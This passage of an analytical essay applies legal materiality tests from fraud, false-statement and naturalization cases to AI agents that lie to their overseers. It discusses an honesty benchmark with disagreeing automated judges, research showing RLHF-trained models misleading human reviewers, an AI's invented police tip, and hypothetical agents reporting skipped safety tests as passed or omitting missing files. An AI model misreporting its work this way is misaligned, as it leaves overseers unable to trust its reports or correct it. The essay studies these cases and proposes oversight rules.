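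The compliance rate also varied by situation, with 77% when the user began with a false premise and 87% in the "accountability" conversations, in which the user wanted an official-style answer. The higher figure is mildly encouraging because the accountability conversations most resemble a report to an overseer. But each situation had only about 30 transcripts, so the gap is about three conversations.

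The choice of judge made the biggest difference. Fogliato and colleagues had each of three models judge its own transcripts and those of the other two. The table gives their figures for the percentage of transcripts each judge considered compliant.

| Chatbot | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
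| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each ranked itself first. That might reflect a bias towards their own answers, but Grok 4.3 ranked itself second and gave all three chatbots high scores. A company choosing between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for honesty would reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two it used as the judge.

Even judges with similar totals can disagree about individual cases. As judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave GPT-5.5 nearly the same compliance rate, 82% and 80%. Of the 120 transcripts, 36 were flagged by at least one judge, but only 10 by both. Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely to flag mild concessions the chatbot made under pressure, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to flag literal errors of fact. The disagreement persisted when the researchers replaced the ten criteria with a single overall question about deception.

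The researchers do not claim that a model is, say, 82% honest, and these results weaken any such claim. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke misconduct, so the rates do not show how often these chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. The results are more useful as a warning about vague words such as "materially", because three judges with the same written definition and the same transcripts applied different thresholds. Dreeben, the government's lawyer in *Gaudin*, worried that juries would likewise reach different conclusions about identical forms.

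A rule for AI agents should therefore define materiality and specify who applies the definition and how strong the evidence must be. If an automated judge applies it, the company should check whether a different judge would reach the same result before it retrains or restricts an agent because of the score.

### Measuring the effect on reviewers

ASSERT can measure how often a model makes statements that could plausibly mislead, but its simulated users don't decide whether to approve a release. Finding out whether false statements change decisions requires an experiment with reviewers.

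The best-known experiment of this kind appears in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers, which were either responses to questions about long reading passages or computer programs, were correct. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often after the training, by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

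This is direct evidence that a model's output can mislead human reviewers even when nobody has trained it to deceive. But the experiment compared two versions of a model whose answers differed in many ways, so it did not isolate the effect of a particular false statement. The reviewers also had little time and were judging whether an answer was right, whereas an overseer may have days and has to decide what to do.

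An experiment closer to the legal question would change one statement and keep everything else the same. Suppose 200 experienced reviewers each decide whether to release the same model. Half read an accurate report, which lists three safety tests as not run. The other half read the same report, except that it falsely lists those tests as passed. If 50 reviewers in the first group and 80 in the second approve the release, the falsehood has raised the approval rate by 30 percentage points.

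That result would be strong evidence that the lie had a natural tendency to influence the decision, but it would not prove that the lie changed any particular reviewer's mind. About 50 of the 80 people who approved the release after reading the false report would presumably have approved it anyway. If the truth never makes a reviewer more willing to approve, the lie accounts for the other 30, or 37.5% of the approvals. The lie therefore probably made no difference to a reviewer chosen at random from those 80. Under an actual-effect test, a company could dismiss each case separately, even though the experiment showed that the lie had changed about 30 decisions.

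A company that uses an automated reviewer can run it on both the false and the accurate version of a report. The ASSERT results suggest running it many times on each, because the GPT-5.5 judge did not give exactly the same total on every pass through the same transcripts. If the reviewer approved the false report once and refused the accurate one once, the difference could be due to chance.

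## Could have changed or did change: the cases compared and applied to AI oversight

Courts and legislatures disagree about how closely a lie must be linked to a decision. The table compares their rules, including how each treats a recipient who already knew the truth.

| Case or law | Question asked | Evidence needed | Whose reaction matters | If the recipient knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
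| *Kungys* (1988) | Did the lie have a natural tendency to influence the decision? | What the official had to decide, and what the true facts would predictably have revealed | An official applying the citizenship requirements | Not addressed |
| *Gaudin* (1995) and later Section 1001 cases | Could the statement have influenced a decision the agency was making? | The agency's decision, and testimony about what bears on it | A reasonable official | Usually no defence |
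| *Escobar* (2016) | How would the truth have been likely to affect payment? | Conditions of payment, the importance of the broken rule, past payments and refusals | A reasonable person or the actual payer; courts disagree about the balance | Payment in full is very strong evidence against materiality |
| Trinity (2017) | As in *Escobar* | The agency's written approval and continued payment | The actual agency | The accuser's burden rises substantially |
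| Triple Canopy (2017) | As in *Escobar* | Common sense, the cover-up, the government's later conduct | Mainly a reasonable buyer | Did not arise |
| *Maslenjak* (2017) | Did the lie play a role in the grant of citizenship? | A disqualifying fact, or one that would have led to an inquiry that predictably found one | A reasonable official properly applying the law | Probably irrelevant |
| Facebook and WhatsApp (2017) | Was the information wrong, and was the company at fault? | The true facts and what staff knew | Nobody's, for a fine | A fine is still possible |
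| *Kousisis* (2025) | Left open | Contract terms and how the parties treated them | Details left open | Thomas would count tolerated violations against materiality |
| SB 53 (2025), false statements | Was the statement "materially" false? | Not defined | Not defined | Not addressed |
| SB 53 (2025), deception by a model | Does the deception show a greater catastrophic risk? | The model's behaviour | Nobody's | Not addressed |

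None of these rules clearly requires proof that the particular person who heard the lie would otherwise have decided differently. *Maslenjak* comes closest, but the jury in such a case considers what a reasonable official would have decided. Most of the rules also depend on identifying a decision that the lie could have affected.

The cases differ most on whose reaction counts, partly because an immigration officer must apply fixed criteria while a paying agency has a choice. In *Kousisis*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) quoted an earlier securities case for the rule that materiality "is judged according to an objective standard". But the Court also cited the Restatement, under which a particular recipient's concerns can count.

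The last column shows that a recipient's knowledge is usually no defence under Section 1001 but can nearly decide a case under the False Claims Act. These results are consistent because the two kinds of case involve different inferences. The FBI agents who questioned McBane knew that he was lying, which shows only that the lie failed. An agency that knows about a violation and pays anyway has shown that the violation may not matter to it. In the example of the AI agent that reported three skipped safety tests as passed, a reviewer who spots the gap and refuses the release provides good evidence that the lie was material, while approving the release despite the gap would be evidence that it wasn't.

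### One hundred false reports

None of these cases was about an AI system's own statements, so what follows is an argument by analogy, and the figures are invented.

Suppose reviewers approve 95% of releases when the agent reports that all tests passed, and 60% when it reports that three were skipped. The releases are otherwise similar. If the agent falsely reports a full set of passes 100 times, reviewers approve 95 of the releases. They would have approved 60 on the true facts. Assuming that the truth never makes approval likelier, the lie changed the other 35 decisions. The chance that it caused any given approval is therefore

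(0.95 − 0.60) / 0.95 ≈ 37%.

An actual-effect test that requires proof on the balance of probabilities would count none of these 100 lies as material, as in the imagined experiment with 200 reviewers. The natural-tendency test would count all of them, including the five that accompanied releases the reviewers refused.

The assumption about the truth makes little difference here. Honest reports would have led to 40 refusals, so the lie could have caused at most 40 of the 95 approvals, or 42%, which is still less than half.

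The cut-off matters far more. If reviewers approved 48% of the releases with honestly reported gaps, the lie would account for 47 of the 95 approvals, and the company would dismiss every case. If they approved 47%, the lie would account for 48, and every approval would count as a breach. A drop of one percentage point in the reviewers' approval rate would therefore move the agent's record from no breaches to 95.

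Suppose the 60% figure comes from a record of 100 earlier releases, and that reviewers knew three tests had been skipped when they considered each one. The skipped tests duplicated other tests in 40 of those releases but not in the remaining 60.

| | All releases | Missing tests duplicated others | Missing tests did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases with known gaps | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Approved | 60 | 38 | 22 |
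| Approval rate on the truth | 60% | 95% | 37% |
| Approval rate on a false report | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that the lie caused an approval | 37% | 0% | 61% |

This kind of evidence matters under *Escobar*. If the agent lied about duplicate tests, the 38 approvals are strong evidence that the gap was immaterial. If it lied about the other kind, the reviewers' 38 refusals support the accuser, and the lie would be material even under an actual-effect test. A lie about duplicates could still be material under the natural-tendency test, because reviewers refused two of those releases and the false report might have kept them from opening the logs.

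*Escobar*'s limits on payment records would apply here too. An approval for internal use only, or on condition that someone runs the missing tests within a week, is more like a partial payment. If the company has since told its reviewers to stop waiving these tests, the old approvals should count for less.

Someone also has to decide which earlier releases are comparable. The team that built the agent will want to call the missing tests duplicates, while its critics will want to call them safety tests. The justices in *Kousisis* had the same difficulty describing PennDOT's bargain. A company could avoid most of the argument by classifying its tests before it uses the agent.

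### Why count lies that could have worked?

A lie that a reviewer catches gives the company valuable evidence about the agent before anyone is hurt. That lie would not be a breach under an actual-effect test. Perjury law would still count it, and Justice Alito pointed out in *Maslenjak* that the statute on unlawful naturalization also covers attempts, so Congress did not intend to reach only people who succeeded.

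Supporters of an actual-effect test could propose punishing attempts too, but attempt usually depends on what the speaker was trying to do, which is the hardest thing to establish about an AI system. The natural-tendency test makes the speaker's aim less important because it mainly concerns the statement and the decision.

Counting only successful lies can also mislead managers about both the reviewers and the agent, because the count depends on how many lies the reviewers catch. Suppose two teams each receive 100 false reports from the same agent. One team catches 90 and the other catches 10. If each undetected lie has a 35% chance of changing the decision, the careful team can expect three or four changed decisions and the careless team 31 or 32. Managers might conclude that the agent is more honest with the careful team and reduce that team's checks. More of the agent's lies would then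 change decisions.

The burden of proof is another problem. Scalia thought in *Kungys* that if the government also had to prove the applicant unqualified, the law would deter "only the most dim-witted of prevaricators". An AI agent may not respond to the threat of a penalty as a person would, but its developer can respond to that threat, and training can change the agent directly. At the 95% and 60% approval rates, a company that trained its agent by penalizing only lies that had probably changed a decision would penalize no lies.

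The best reply is that "could have influenced" excludes too little. Almost anything in a safety report might lead some reviewer to ask another question. In *McBane*, even a lie that could not have influenced its audience was material. Kagan worried in *Maslenjak* that counting every false answer would give prosecutors "nearly limitless leverage" over new citizens, including someone who had been too embarrassed to mention an online support group. A manager who wanted to discredit an AI agent, or the team that built it, could use small errors in the same way.

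That objection is a good reason to limit the subjects and decisions a rule covers, but a weaker reason to require that a false statement had an effect. A rule could cover false statements about which tests ran, what they found and what the agent did, but exclude those about when testing began unless the time affects the release.

### Why require an effect?

AI agents can produce false statements much faster than people can judge them. If a company's agents file 10,000 reports a week, each with 20 factual statements, and 1% of the statements are wrong, the company has 2,000 falsehoods to assess. Assessing them at half an hour each would occupy 25 people full-time. Most of the errors would be harmless, and the serious ones would be easy to miss among them.

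The courts have had similar worries. In *Kousisis*, Justice Gorsuch quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay and his colleagues, who drafted a penal code for India in 1837 and warned that a law against every deceit for gain would make criminals of "thousands of buyers and sellers". In *Escobar*, Justice Thomas objected to labelling every rule a condition of payment, and his objection applies equally to an instruction that treats all of an agent's statements as critical.

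But requiring an effect would make the 2,000 cases harder to judge, because for each falsehood someone would have to work out what a reviewer would have done after learning the truth. Sorting statements by subject takes much less work, and software can do some of it.

The better argument for requiring an effect is that the consequences can be severe. Withdrawing a model can disrupt customers who did nothing wrong, and a large fine punishes a company that its own agent may have deceived. Gorsuch's injury rule in *Kousisis* and Kagan's defence for qualified citizens both protect people whose lies did no harm. On the same principle, a model that turns out to be safe should stay in use, even if the agent lied about how the model's safety was established.

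The reply is that an overseer loses something even when a lie leads to the right result. In *Kousisis*, Justice Barrett quoted Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1932 that a man is cheated even if "he gets a quid pro quo of equal value". Margrethe Vestager, the EU competition commissioner when the European Commission fined Facebook, said the Commission must be able to decide "in full knowledge of accurate facts".

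American fraud law doesn't protect this interest when it is the only one harmed. In *Ciminelli*, a 2023 case that Barrett discussed, the Supreme Court held that wire fraud does not cover a scheme that deprives a victim only of information useful for making economic decisions. There is no reason to copy that limit in a rule for AI oversight, because a reviewer's main protection against a dangerous model is accurate information. But depriving a reviewer of information for a week does much less harm than releasing a dangerous model, so the penalty should be correspondingly smaller.

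### When the developer keeps using a model that lied

Suppose a developer learns that its model has been sending false reports to the safety team but keeps the model in service. The developer's lawyers could cite *Escobar* and argue that the lies were immaterial because the company knew about them and still used the model.

Some courts would take the argument seriously. LexBlog's *Fifth Circuit Relies on Escobar in Vacating $663 Million FCA Judgment* (2017) reports that the judges who ruled for Trinity quoted another court's view that courts "should not ignore what actually occurred". Another LexBlog post quotes them as saying that, with lives at stake, the government had "strong incentives to reject nonconforming products". The same inference might seem to apply to a dangerous AI model.

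Unlike the Highway Administration, which did not earn its revenue from guardrails, an AI developer has a strong incentive to keep a profitable model, so its conduct after release is less reliable evidence of what it would have done before. Suppose postponing a release to run three missing tests would have cost $200,000, while withdrawing the model a month later would cost $5 million. If the company values avoiding the untested risk at $1 million, it would have postponed the release but will not withdraw the model. Its decision to keep the model shows that it values avoiding the risk at less than $5 million, but not whether it would have spent $200,000 to do so.

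A more basic difference is that the speaker and the recipient in *Escobar* were on opposite sides of a contract, and the government had nothing to gain from excusing the clinic's falsehoods. With an AI model, the developer may be both the recipient of the lie and the company that would suffer if the lie counted as material. If the developer's tolerance were strong evidence of immateriality, it could excuse its own models by ignoring what it discovered. It could even collect examples of its own indifference, much as Thomas suggested in *Kousisis* that defendants in later cases might collect examples of the government paying contractors whose violations it knew about.

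An outside regulator should therefore give a developer's continued use little weight unless the circumstances make it informative. Continued use would be stronger evidence if the person who decided on it had no stake in the product, had authority to withdraw it, knew exactly what was false, and recorded why the falsehood did not matter. It would be weaker evidence if the developer was still investigating.

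Commercial pressure can also affect what would have happened if the report had been truthful. If managers had ordered the release regardless of the test results, the false report changed nothing, and an actual-effect test would excuse it because oversight had already failed. Kagan's reasonable-official approach avoids this result, as long as the company's release policy defines when a reviewer must refuse a release.

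### Rerunning an automated reviewer

A company that uses an AI model as the reviewer can test the effect of a lie more directly. It restores the version of the model that made the decision, with the same instructions and files. It then runs the review many times with the false statement and many times with the true one, changing nothing else.

The Commission's "even if" assessment in the Facebook case is the closest precedent for a rerun, although the Commission made it before its decision, whereas a rerun comes afterwards.

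Suppose the company runs each version 200 times, and the reviewer approves the false report 190 times and the accurate one 120 times. The lie raised the approval rate by 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points. That is far better evidence than any of the courts had about an individual official.

Even so, it would not satisfy an actual-effect test on the balance of probabilities. The rates are still 95% and 60%, so the chance that the lie caused the original approval is still about 37%. The company now knows precisely how much the lie influenced its reviewer, but it cannot tell whether the lie changed the original decision. It could tell only if the reviewer always gave the same answer to the same report. Reusing the original random settings would not help, because a change in the report can alter everything the reviewer writes afterwards.

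A rerun has other limits:

- Someone has to decide what the true report would have said. "Three tests skipped" may lead to a different decision from "three tests skipped because a file was missing". If the corrected report also reveals that the agent lied earlier, the reviewer may be reacting to the dishonesty, and Scalia and White disagreed in *Kungys* about whether that reaction should count.
- An honest report might have led the reviewer to ask questions or order new tests. The company would have to supply the answers, and some of them may no longer be available.
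- If the automated reviewer only advised a person, the rerun measures its advice and not the person's decision.
- The company may have retired the old version of the reviewer, or the websites and databases it consulted may have changed.
- A badly designed reviewer may approve everything. The rerun would show no effect, and the worst reviewers would excuse the most lies.

The last problem is another reason to use a reasonable reviewer as the standard. The company could give the two reports to several well-tested reviewers besides the one that made the decision. If most of them respond to the missing tests, the lie had a natural tendency to influence a competent reviewer, even if the company used a poor one. A large effect on the company's own reviewer would still matter when the company decides what to do about the release.

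### Rules that combine the tests

A company or regulator can use different standards for different purposes. The EU separates a fine for false information from the power to reopen an approval, and SB 53 separates reporting from penalties. The rules below extend that approach. They are a proposal based on the cases and are not law anywhere.

| Consequence | What someone must show | Nearest model |
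|---|---|---|
| Record the falsehood and tell the recipient | It was false or misleading and could have influenced a decision, including a decision to look further | *Kungys* and *Gaudin* |
| Restrict or retrain the agent | A reasonable reviewer would have cared about the truth, or the company's records show that its reviewers usually did | *Escobar* |
| Suspend an approval | The falsehood concerned a requirement for approval; the developer can end the suspension by proving that the requirement was met | *Kungys* and *Maslenjak* |
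| Impose a severe penalty on a company or employee | The company or employee was at fault, and the truth would have led a reasonable reviewer to refuse, or to investigate and predictably find a reason to refuse | *Maslenjak* |

If the company uses the low threshold for recording a falsehood, it needs to limit recording to a list of subjects, or it will have the 2,000 weekly cases described above. It could count minor errors on those subjects in a weekly total. It should not need to establish what the agent knew, because the recipient needs the correction whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

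Restricting an agent is more a precaution than a punishment, so it should not require proof of an actual effect. A pattern of small falsehoods could justify a restriction even if no single one would. A company could also follow *Therasense* and treat outright false claims more severely than omissions.

Suspension uses a presumption because the evidence is often missing. In *Maslenjak* the Supreme Court quoted a 1946 antitrust case for the principle that "the wrongdoer shall bear the risk of the uncertainty" that the wrong created. If the agent lied about three tests, the company would presume the model unfit until the developer ran those tests on a saved copy and the copy passed.

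The principle fits an AI developer less well than it fits Maslenjak. She told the lie herself, whereas a developer may have been honest and careful even if its agent was not. But the developer chose the agent, keeps the logs and can run the missing tests, so it can resolve the uncertainty more easily than anyone else. That justifies making the developer prove the model's fitness, but not treating its failure to do so as proof of fraud, which is why the severe penalty separately requires fault.

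The presumption also works poorly in practice for judgments such as whether a model's risks are acceptable, though it works well for tests with a clear pass mark. For such judgments, the best substitute is probably a fresh review by someone who didn't make the original decision.

#### The Philadelphia tip

The police were not overseers of Claude Haiku 4.5, because they were not deciding whether anyone could train or use it. A rule limited to oversight decisions would not cover the invented tip. To cover it, the rule would have to extend to statements an AI system makes to outside officials.

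With that extension, the tip would be recordable because it could have influenced which leads a detective chose. The model's intent wouldn't matter, and neither would the filter that apparently stopped the tip.

The evidence would also support restrictions on the agent, because a reasonable detective would want to know that nobody had seen anything. Anthropic's suspension of live internet access for its internal evaluations was a broader precaution of the same kind. A severe penalty would be harder to justify, because someone would have to show that the company was at fault and that the truth would have changed what a reasonable detective did. The published facts do not establish either.

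The presumption has little to do here, because there was no approval to suspend.

#### The missing files

OpenAI's finding about omitted obstacles gives only a rate, so the rules have to be applied to a specific case, such as the invoice report that doesn't mention that the March statement is missing. If the manager is about to certify the accounts, that half-truth could influence the decision, so the agent's operator should record and correct it.

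If the missing file were a logo, the omission would probably not meet the lowest threshold. If it were an optional appendix that managers had knowingly done without in 38 of 40 earlier reports, *Escobar* would suggest that its omission was immaterial too, and retraining the agent over it would be hard to defend. The operator might still want to keep count of such omissions, because an agent that leaves out unimportant obstacles may also leave out important ones.

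The presumption suits the March statement well. The operator would treat the accounts as unchecked until someone found the statement and compared it with the invoices. If everything matched, the certification could stand, although the omission would remain on the agent's record. If three invoices did not match, the certification could be withdrawn without anyone having to work out what the manager would have done.
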